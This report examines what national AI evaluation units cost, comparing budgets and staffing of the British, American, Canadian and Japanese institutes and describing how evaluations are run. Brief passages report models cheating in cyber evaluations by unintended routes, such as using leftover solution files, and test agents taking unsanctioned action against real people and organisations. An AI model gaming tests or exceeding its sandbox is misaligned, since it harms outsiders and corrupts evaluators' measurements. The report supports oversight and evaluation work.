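# What a Minimal National AI Evaluation Unit Costs: Budgets, Staff and Compute

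## What does a national AI evaluation unit do, and what must it pay for?

A national AI evaluation unit is a government team that tests AI models and advises the state on what the results mean. Most of these are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, with the right tools attached, work through long tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier models, also run most of the tests on them. The UK government, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave this as a reason for a public testing body, since no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results.

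The evaluation team usually sits inside a national institute, which may also do research, write guidance and give out grants. Known budgets run from a few million dollars a year to about a hundred million. A smaller state can learn little from that range about what a minimal credible unit would cost. Such a unit is the smallest one whose findings on a stated, limited set of questions an informed outsider would have reason to trust.

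### How the institutes arose

The institutes date from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute records that 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety there, and that 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Britain and the United States announced their institutes that month and that Japan followed in February 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to connect such institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

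The two oldest institutes and the network have since changed their names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The network also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 the UK government announced the new one, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

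Few of these bodies can order a company to do anything. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared the network's members and found that only the European Union's AI Office had a regulatory role. The UK government wrote that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. A body without regulatory powers costs less because it needs no inspectors or enforcement lawyers, but it sees unreleased models only if the developers agree. Critics cited in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, worry that such closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality.

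### One evaluation, from question to report

Suppose a ministry asks whether a new model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a hospital's computer network. This case is invented, but the steps follow two accounts of actual practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the NAAIMES network's shared guidance, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes British methods.

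**Choosing the risk.** The unit has to define "break into" as something a test can measure, such as how often the model gets from an ordinary user's account to the patient records on a simulated network. NAAIMES asks evaluators to write down this definition, and what it leaves out, before they test anything. The AI Security Institute also maps the path from a capability to real harm, which often requires sensitive information about attackers. The network's members still disagree about whether every evaluation needs such a map, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. At this stage the unit pays for a security specialist, perhaps with a clearance, and an official who knows what the ministry has to decide. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of money to start from that decision and ask which results would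 change it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

**Building or borrowing tasks.** Borrowing tasks is cheap. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Singapore has a counterpart called Moonshot. Both come with many public tests installed. But public tests become less useful over time. The answers may end up in a model's training data, or all the best models may score near the top, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. A unit will therefore need at least some private tasks to assess new models. In cyber security, the usual format is "capture the flag", where the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system, and software can score the result. Other subjects need open questions, for which outside experts write marking schemes. A second model marks the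 answers, and people check a sample of its marks.

**Obtaining the model.** The unit can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it on its own hardware. For a closed model on public sale, it pays per token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. For an unreleased model, it needs the developer's consent. Even a publicly sold model can be hard to test properly, because its safeguards may make it refuse the task, and a refusal is little evidence of what the model could do if someone bypassed them. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a version without the safeguards, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the engineers who know it best.

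**Eliciting its ability.** Elicitation means finding the tools, prompts and settings that bring out a model's full ability in a test. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while tuning the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score can make it look stronger. NAAIMES suggests splitting the tasks into separate groups: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This split is a rule of thumb for small collections of tasks; a very large collection can use a smaller share for tuning.

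The split leaves fewer tasks for the final test, which makes the score less precise. Of 100 tasks, perhaps 24 would remain. If the model solved half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way (own calculation, from 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24)). So a unit has to buy or write far more tasks than it uses for its published score. Elicitation also takes much of the technical staff's time (the researchers and engineers who build, run or analyse tests), and it has no clear end point. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling of a model's ability.

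**Running repeated attempts.** A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so it has to try each task several times. Every attempt uses inference compute, the computing power spent on running a trained model rather than training it. Evaluators limit the cost with a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising this limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) and how fast the frontier appears to move. A unit with little money for compute may therefore tell its ministry that a model is weaker than a well-funded attacker would find it. Other ways of saving money don't distort the results like this. NAAIMES recommends a small trial run first, to catch faults before they become expensive, and the AI Security Institute has released a tool that stops testing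 wherever the estimate is already precise enough.

A hacking test also needs a sealed environment. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test systems and says work remains. This happened at an institute with more than 100 technical staff, so a unit of ten should not assume it would do better.

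**Comparing with people.** A human baseline measures how well, or how fast, people do the same task as the model. Without one, a score is hard to interpret. On the AI Security Institute's private question sets, experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, so a model that scores 50% in biology does better than the experts. The unit must find and pay suitable participants, and decide how long they get and whether they may use the internet. The ministry asked whether the model would *help* a criminal. A human uplift study tests this directly by having some people work with the model and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies are slow, and the AI Security Institute does not consider them practical for every subject.

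**Reading the transcripts.** Models sometimes reach the flag by an unintended route, such as finding a solution file that the testers left on the machine. They also misread instructions or quietly decline the task. None of this is visible in the average score. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a published score is hard to defend if nobody has read the transcripts. Software can search the transcripts for suspicious passages, but staff still have to check a sample by hand. The network's members agree that even an evaluation with few resources should include such checks.

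**Reporting.** The ministry needs the result, its margin of error, the effort that went into elicitation and the limits of the test, in language a non-specialist can follow. Interpreting the results is the part of the job that matters most to a minister, but it has the least shared method because NAAIMES leaves it outside its guidance. It falls to managers and policy staff, who have to start early. Because testing windows are short, the British institute has its experiments and draft reports reviewed and approved before it receives the model. In 2024 it expected a light automated round to take one to two weeks from start to report, and tests with extensive work by human experts to take several weeks.

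### Three levels of ambition

Not every unit has to do all of this. To make the costs clearer, this report uses its own three levels, which have no official standing.

A unit at the *review level* checks and interprets tests that others have run. It can tell a minister whether a developer's published results support the developer's claims, but not whether another team running the same tests would get the same results.

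At the *released-model level*, the unit also runs its own tests on publicly available models. It can then measure, for example, how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A unit at this level cannot determine a model's capabilities before its release.

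A unit at the *pre-release level* also tests frontier models before their developers release them, as the British and American institutes jointly did for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It can report whether a new model is better than its predecessor at a given kind of attack while the developer still has time to respond. It cannot certify that the model is safe; the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for that. The work also involves handling commercial secrets, so the British institute limits access to named groups of staff and uses code names for companies and testing exercises.

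The table sets out what each level has to pay for (own assessment).

| Cost component | Review level | Released-model level | Pre-release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | A few, to check methods and data | Enough to build, run and analyse tests | More, available at short notice |
| Access to the model | None | Public prices or a free download | An agreement with the developer |
| Inference compute | Little or none | For every test run | For every test run, within a short window |
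| Test materials | None | Largely public, some private | Largely private |
| Secure facilities | Normal government security | A sealed test environment | A sealed environment, plus protection of company secrets |
| Outside experts | Occasional advice | Task writing and human baselines | The same, plus probing of the model by hand |
| Management | Interpretation and reporting | The same, plus quality control | The same, plus relations with developers |

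### Why an announced sum is not a budget

The budgets of existing institutes seldom show what these components cost, partly because published figures refer to different stages of public funding. A government may *announce* or *request* a sum. A legislature may *authorise* an activity, which permits spending on it. An *appropriation* is money the legislature has voted, and the institute may *spend* a different amount.

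In the United States, theigures for requested and allocated funding have differed widely. CSIS reported in 2024 that the president's budget for the 2025 fiscal year requested an increase of $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work, while technology companies were still urging Congress to authorise the institute. Two years later the Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The two sums do not cover quite the same work, but the request would have been a poor estimate of the centre's budget.

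Multi-year totals can also mislead, because the annual budget depends on how many years they cover. Canada pledged C$50 million in April 2024, about US$36 million at the rate CSIS used that year, but CSIS could find no stated period. The pledge would come to C$25 million (US$18 million) a year over two years, or C$10 million (US$7 million) a year over five (own calculation).

An institute that funds university research also counts those grants among its resources, though they pay for none of its own testing. The British institute's Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers, had reached £27 million by February 2026 (about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound, the rate implied by CSIS's 2024 figures; own calculation), including contributions from partners.

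Other resources do not appear in the accounts as money. The AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion at the same rate) of public computing power, over twenty times its yearly funding (own calculation). That figure covers entire national supercomputing programmes, and the institute's share of their use is much smaller.

Staff can be equally hard to trace, since a ministry or laboratory may second people to an institute and keep paying them. France is the extreme case, because four existing public bodies do INESIA's work together. Its founders created no new legal entity, as Inria, the French computing research institute, explains in *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. In the United States, the head of the centre's parent institute is also the centre's acting director, so another budget presumably covers the centre's most senior post.

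## What do the United Kingdom and the United States spend?

Britain's AI Security Institute has a planned budget of £60 million for the current financial year. Its American counterpart has about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. Newspapers and officials also quote £100 million, £240 million, $10 million, $28 million and $100 million for the same two bodies. Most of these figures are correct, but they cover different periods or come from different stages of the budget process. This section converts pounds to dollars at the 2024 rate of $1.30 to the pound (own calculation).

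### Britain: £60 million a year, and perhaps £100 million soon

In 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $130 million) in initial funding for the taskforce that became the institute. It gave no yearly rate, so the later figure of £66 million a year doesn't show that the institute's funding fell by a third.

The clearest yearly figures come from the research and development plans of the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT allots the institute £66 million ($86 million) for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million ($78 million) a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

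The £240 million reported in the press in 2025 covers April 2026 to March 2030. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it that June as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan. A column in Mint later wrote that the institute "got" £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, as if it had both at once. The £66 million is for the year before the £240 million starts.

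The institute's website still lists a budget of £66 million per financial year. Under the ministry's plan, the budget fell by 9% to £60 million in April 2026 and stays flat until 2030. With inflation at 2% a year, the last of those budgets would buy what about £57 million buys today (own calculation). The institute is the best-funded body of its kind but a small item in its ministry's plans. The National Measurement System, Britain's programme for measurement standards, gets £131 million ($170 million) in 2026/27, more than twice as much.

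The government changed course in October 2026. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million ($156 million) to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in the Budget.

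The Treasury's announcement doesn't say how many years the £120 million covers. Neither does techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from a trade association that had lobbied for more money for the institute, which lists the item as "another £120m". Added to the planned £60 million a year, the new money would bring the annual budget to £120 million ($156 million) over two years, £100 million ($130 million) over three or £90 million ($117 million) over four (own calculation). Three years seems most likely, because the same announcement spreads £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, "over the next three years", and DSIT's current plans have three financial years left after this one. The figure of £100 million a year remains a guess until the government publishes a yearly allocation.

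The Budget also included £40 million ($52 million) for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents caused by rogue AI agents, and £165 million ($215 million) for a biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory. This work is close to the institute's, but the items are separate, and adding them to the institute's budget would overstate what Britain spends on evaluation.

### What the British budget covers

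The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but its website doesn't give their size or the total headcount. Dividing the £66 million budget by 100 gives £660,000 ($858,000) per technical post, which is an upper limit because there are more than 100 such posts (own calculation). This is more than any government researcher costs, because the budget also has to cover other staff, model use, outside contractors and grants. A small state therefore can't estimate the cost of a ten-person unit by taking a tenth of the British budget.

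The institute also does much more than test models. Its research areas include how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to oversee those that do not, and how society can withstand widespread AI use. It offers outside researchers more than £15 million ($20 million) in grants. A state that only wanted to know whether new models help hackers would need none of this, although the research probably helps the institute recruit people who could work for an AI company instead.

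The institute also has priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion ($2 billion), which comes on top of its budget. This computing power belongs to the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers, and to the national exascale programme, which is building a much larger machine. The institute will probably benefit more in future, because the settlement that fixed its budget until 2030 also pays for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. A smaller state without a public supercomputer would have to buy the equivalent from its evaluation budget.

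Public supercomputers mainly help with open-weight models and the institute's own research. They cannot run a closed model unless its developer hands over the trained parameters, so the institute still depends on developers for access to most frontier models.

### The United States: $10 million and a loan

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reproduces the wording, which allots the centre "up to $10,000,000" of that money. This is a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum. The centre had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

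The other common figure, about $15 million, includes borrowed money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the centre has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan is split over two years, adding $5 million to each year's $10 million. When it runs out, the centre's funding will return to $10 million a year unless Congress votes more. A temporary loan suits equipment or a one-off software project better than permanent posts.

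For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $28.0 million for the centre, up from $11.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has modelled the centre's costs, gives the request as $27 million. The two figures probably differ only in their starting point. NIST's slides show an increase of $17 million, which gives $28 million when added to a base of $11 million and $27 million when added to the $10 million that Congress appropriated (own calculation).

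The money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing the most advanced Chinese models, and tracking AI progress in general. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (percentage: own calculation). The centre would therefore grow while its parent organisation, which it relies on for support, shrinks.

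The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) is less generous, providing "up to" $15 million for the centre. That must also cover a new grant programme for the security of AI chips, including ways to verify a chip's location. The committee does not say how much should go to the grants, so the increase for testing could be well below $5 million. The committee approved the bill in May on a party-line vote, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

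The Senate's version came six months later. The bill text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), is dated 12 November and marked as a draft for the committee's use before members debate it. The summary, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for the centre.

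A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer another reason. A House rule stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20 million for the centre.

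Neither figure is much use as an estimate of cost, because the $20 million reflects a procedural limit and the $100 million is its sponsor's rough idea of the right scale. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also included $100 million for the centre in a much broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which they have not introduced.

| Sum for the American centre | Origin | Stage |
|---|---|---|
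| Up to $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | Appropriation |
| $5 million a year for two years | Technology Modernization Fund | Loan |
| $28 million | White House, fiscal 2027 | Request |
| Up to $15 million, including chip-security grants | House Appropriations Committee, fiscal 2027 | Committee bill |
| $20 million a year | H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorisation, approved in committee |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

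None of the proposals for fiscal 2027 had become law by mid-November 2026. Congress had passed no regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to the Congressional Research Service, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, and in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, Neenan (2026) thought another was possible. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reported that, as the deadline approached, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said Congress still had to agree on its overall spending totals.

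Temporary laws of this kind largely continue the previous year's spending. If that holds for the centre, it has about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December (own calculation). A manager there can't safely offer a researcher a permanent post based on a $28 million request. The British institute has less room to grow, but it has a planned figure for each year until 2030.

### Does Britain really spend six times as much?

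Transformer wrote in 2026 that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim holds if the comparison uses £66 million and counts the American loan.

| British budget | Multiple of $15 million (with the loan) | Multiple of $10 million (appropriation only) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($86 million), 2025/26 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
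| £60 million ($78 million), 2026/27 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| £100 million ($130 million), if the new money runs for three years | 8.7 | 13.0 |

(All multiples: own calculation.)

For the current year, the British institute's funding is closer to five times the US centre's than six. The gap will widen from 2027 if the new British money runs for three years and Congress keeps the centre's funding flat. If Congress instead granted the full $28 million, the British institute would have 4.6 times as much as the centre.

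The comparison also depends on which work each country assigns to its institute. The American centre is one part of NIST's AI work, and the rest receives at least $45 million a year. The British institute's £66 million is only 1.6 times NIST's full $55 million for AI (own calculation). The British institute does some of the same kinds of work that NIST does outside the centre, such as research on how to measure AI systems. But British researchers outside the institute also work on AI measurement, so the fairest multiple probably lies between 1.6 and 5.7.

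The claim about staff is harder to check because Transformer gives the ratio without either headcount, and the British institute publishes only the number of its technical staff. By that ratio, the American centre has at most 33 people for every 100 at the British institute. The centre therefore probably has a few dozen people, but the available figures don't support a more precise estimate.

If both ratios are right, the British institute has up to 1.9 times as much money per employee (own calculation, from 5.7 divided by 3). British salaries are unlikely to explain this. Grants and research beyond testing probably account for part of the difference, and NIST may pay some of the American centre's overheads. In that case, the centre's budget understates what a state would spend to run such a body outside an existing agency.

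### What each body has produced

The British institute tests leading models before and after release. In 2026 it measured how far open models trail closed ones, reported that models had cheated in its cyber tests, and disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outsiders. It also publishes a regular report on frontier AI trends and gives away its testing software, so other governments get some of the benefit of British spending for free.

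The American centre's record is harder to see because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. A short list of publications since then is therefore not evidence that the centre is doing little. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it still tests frontier models and does research, as it has since its founding. Its staff include Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

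One outside measure is the credit developers give in their system cards, which describe a new model and its testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Neither card lists any that the American centre found, according to Transformer.

This favours the British institute, but two documents are a small sample. Companies choose what to include in their system cards, and the American centre may have given them findings that they left out or that were too sensitive to publish. The centre also spends part of its time on foreign models, whose developers would have little reason to credit it. A fairer test would compare how many models each body examined, how long it had to test them and which faults the developers fixed as a result. Transformer's comparison includes none of this information,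 so it can't show how much testing an extra million dollars buys.

The output figures support a narrower conclusion, that a body with about $15 million a year can attract well-known researchers and test frontier models before or soon after release, without a budget as large as the British one. Its tests may not be as thorough as the British ones, however, as the system cards suggest that they may find less.

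### Money without authority

Many American lawmakers attribute the centre's weakness to a lack of money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly because its experts could earn so much more from private employers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said she would have voted for the $100 million. In an April letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations also urged House appropriators to raise the centre's funding, but did not name a sum (ARI, 2026).

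Transformer argues that the centre lacks authority as much as money. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. When the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But the decision resulted from a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's findings appear to have had little effect on it.

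That episode is good evidence for Transformer's view, because a larger budget would not have changed the outcome. The centre had the staff and access it needed and produced its results in time, but it had no part in the decision. Other events of the year also support this view. In April, for example, the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. However, Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, and it reports that the centre may yet have a "crucial" role in the voluntary model standards that the White House is preparing.

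The British institute has no regulatory powers either, and its influence seems to come from its position in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can act on the institute's findings. These arrangements cost little, but they depend on particular people and could disappear with a change of government.

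H.R. 9363 would make the American centre harder to abolish or ignore by writing it into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill's $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, slightly better. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, to another Commerce Department office or a new agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department, such as the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Promoting economic growth is the Commerce Department's main task, but not the Department of Energy's.

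## What do Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore spend, and how do the six compare?

Canada has promised its institute an average of C$10 million a year, and more than half of that pays for outside research. Japan gave its institute ¥380 million in one supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion in the next, when the institute still had only about 30 staff. South Korea and Singapore have no confirmed budget figures. Each of the four institutes is inside an existing ministry, agency, laboratory or university, so part of its cost may appear in the host's accounts.

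This report converts Canadian dollars at US$0.70, the December 2026 rate implied by Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services*. It converts yen at 150 to the US dollar, the rate Japan's Cabinet Office used in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute. All conversions are this report's own calculations.

### Canada: less than half for the government's own work

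Canada pledged C$50 million (US$35 million) over five years, an average of C$10 million (US$7 million) a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Canadian institute abbreviates its name to CAISI, as the American centre did, so a search for the figure could confuse the two.

The larger share goes to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds researchers and already ran the national AI strategy. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that CIFAR was to get C$27 million (US$19 million). CIFAR spends the money on researcher-led projects. It also helps Canada's three AI institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montréal, hire staff scientists.

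That leaves C$23 million for everything else, or C$4.6 million (US$3.2 million) a year (own calculation). An office in the innovation ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The federal National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses.

Even the C$4.6 million is an upper limit on what Canada's government spends on testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists 13 government-directed projects. Some produce benchmarks and evaluations for AI models, while others deal with deepfake detection or safe robots. The note doesn't give the cost of any individual project.

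The Canadian AI Safety Institute's website gives no headcount. If each person cost as much as at the American centre (about $333,000 of budget per head, see below), C$4.6 million would pay for about ten people (own calculation). This is only a rough guide because the National Research Council's researchers may split their time between this work and other projects, and the council may cover some of their costs itself.

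CIFAR has started slowly, awarding C$2.4 million (US$1.7 million) to 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). That is 44% of the C$5.4 million a year that would come from splitting its C$27 million evenly over five years (own calculation). The staff scientists and CIFAR's own administration also cost money, so the difference isn't necessarily unspent.

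Some of these grants do pay for testing. Toronto's Vector Institute, for example, used one to assess the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. But the researchers choose the questions, so a minister who needs to know within a month whether a new model helps hackers can't rely on a grant programme for the answer.

In July 2025 the Canadian institute committed C$1 million (US$0.7 million), through CIFAR, to the British institute's Alignment Project, as the ministry announced in *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025). Britain counts partners' contributions in the project's total, so adding the two countries' AI safety spending together would count this money twice.

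### New Canadian money since 2026

Canada promised another C$50 million in June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says the money will help the institute track new risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* describes the sum as a top-up, so it should be in addition to the original C$50 million.

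The pledge has no stated period, but a senior official told reporters that the government expected most of the strategy's outcomes by 2031, which suggests about five years. The institute would then have C$20 million (US$14 million) a year while the existing and new funding overlap, close to the American centre's current $15 million. If the new money were spread over three years instead, the total would be about C$27 million (US$19 million) a year (own calculation). The government hasn't said how much of the new money will go to CIFAR. If the split stays the same, the state's own share under the five-year assumption would be C$9.2 million (US$6.4 million) a year (own calculation).

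The federal budget of November 2026 doesn't seem to have added any money for the institute. BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* lists the main AI measures, including C$6.2 million over four years for Canada's membership of an international AI partnership, but no item for the institute. A month later the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million (US$1.4 million) for the institute's research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). This may be new money or part of the C$50 million promised in June.

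Canada has put far more into research outside the institute. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Canada announced C$150 million (US$105 million) for LawZero, a Montréal organisation that develops safe AI systems, alongside €100 million from Germany. Canada's contribution is three times the institute's original five-year budget. Canada would therefore rank much higher in a comparison of national spending on AI safety than in one limited to evaluation.

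The Canadian institute seems to work at the released-model level. When it opened, the government had not decided whether it would try to test models before release, a senior official told Hemmadi. The institute has since taken part in joint tests with other institutes and agreed to work with the Canadian developer Cohere on safety research and testing, but neither is clear evidence of regular access to unreleased frontier models. This could change, because the government promises closer work with frontier companies in its new strategy. The government has not said how much computing power the institute has. The strategy includes a large public supercomputer, but not until 2031.

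### Japan: a small team with a sudden windfall

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a presentation by the institute's secretariat, lists twelve ministries and agencies and five public research or technology bodies as participants. The Cabinet Office runs a council that coordinates government policy. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO.

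Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in the secretariat behind this structure in April 2026. Some of them also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is lower than 31. The Cabinet Office doesn't say how many are technical staff.

The institute's funding is harder to describe because the known sums come from supplementary budgets, which Japan's parliament passes during the financial year in addition to the regular budget. The institute received ¥380 million ($2.5 million) from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) from the fiscal 2025 one, 23 times as much (own calculation). Neither sum is a dependable yearly income, and in April 2026 the government was still considering how to give the institute stable funding.

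It had to do so because the prime minister wanted a much larger body. On 19 December 2025, Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people, as many as in Britain. The same day, a committee of her party proposed 60 as the first step. Under the draft plan, staff would reach 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date set for 200.

Japan hopes to fill some of the posts with officials from other ministries. The plan describes 13 secondments of one to two years, though the number was still under negotiation:

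| Work | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for sectors such as health care and robotics, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Administration, contracts and relations with companies | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Relations with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use AI | 1 |

None of these jobs is mainly about testing models, so the institute must recruit its testers elsewhere. It was hiring researchers and engineers at the time. The party committee proposed letting it pay more than the civil service does, but the plan does not say that the government has accepted the proposal.

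### What Japan's money buys

The ¥8.8 billion covers much more than an evaluation team. Part of it pays for methods of checking what models write in Japanese, and for guidelines and tools for assessing AI agents. Another part goes to the national laboratory AIST for research and standards on robots that work alongside people. The money also funds studies to prepare for testing frontier models before release, aimed at securing a dedicated test environment and computing power. Japan's Cabinet Office doesn't break the sum down, so the share for testing is unknown.

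Private companies do some of the work. In one project, Japan's Cabinet Office says it transfers money to the economy ministry, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA then pays contractors. The same money could therefore appear in three sets of accounts. The project also includes benchmarks for eight categories, among them security, AI agents and robotics, whereas a minimal credible unit would start with one or two.

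Other published totals are even less useful as budgets for the institute. The government's economic package of late 2025 included ¥24 billion ($160 million) for making AI more trustworthy. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, that sum covers the institute, but also research on generative models, work against online disinformation and support for countries in South-East Asia. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists a fiscal 2026 request of what appears to be ¥680 million ($4.5 million) for a single project on the security of AI agents, which the institute shares with partner bodies.

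The Cabinet Office writes that before the expansion, the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. It relied on results from the national research institutes, which it had no authority to direct, and had recently begun to hire contractors. The technology company NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful content, and the institute released it under its own name. The institute mainly produced guides for companies, and did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to influence users' political views.

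This puts the Japanese institute at the review level in April 2026, even though it had led the international network's work on joint testing. Its July presentation still consists mostly of guides, on subjects from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to the duties of a chief AI officer. The ¥8.8 billion could take it to the released-model level once the test environment is working. In October 2025 the institute signed an agreement with Anthropic to exchange information and develop tests, and the government wants to use such agreements to evaluate companies' new products. The Cabinet Office's summary of the agreement does not mention access to unreleased models.

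Experts the government consulted advised it to set priorities that fit the institute's resources. The plan still gives the institute tasks in testing, standards, certification, incident reporting, international relations and advice to ministries. If the institute has 60 people, or even 100, its testing team could remain quite small.

### South Korea and Singapore: hosts but no confirmed budgets

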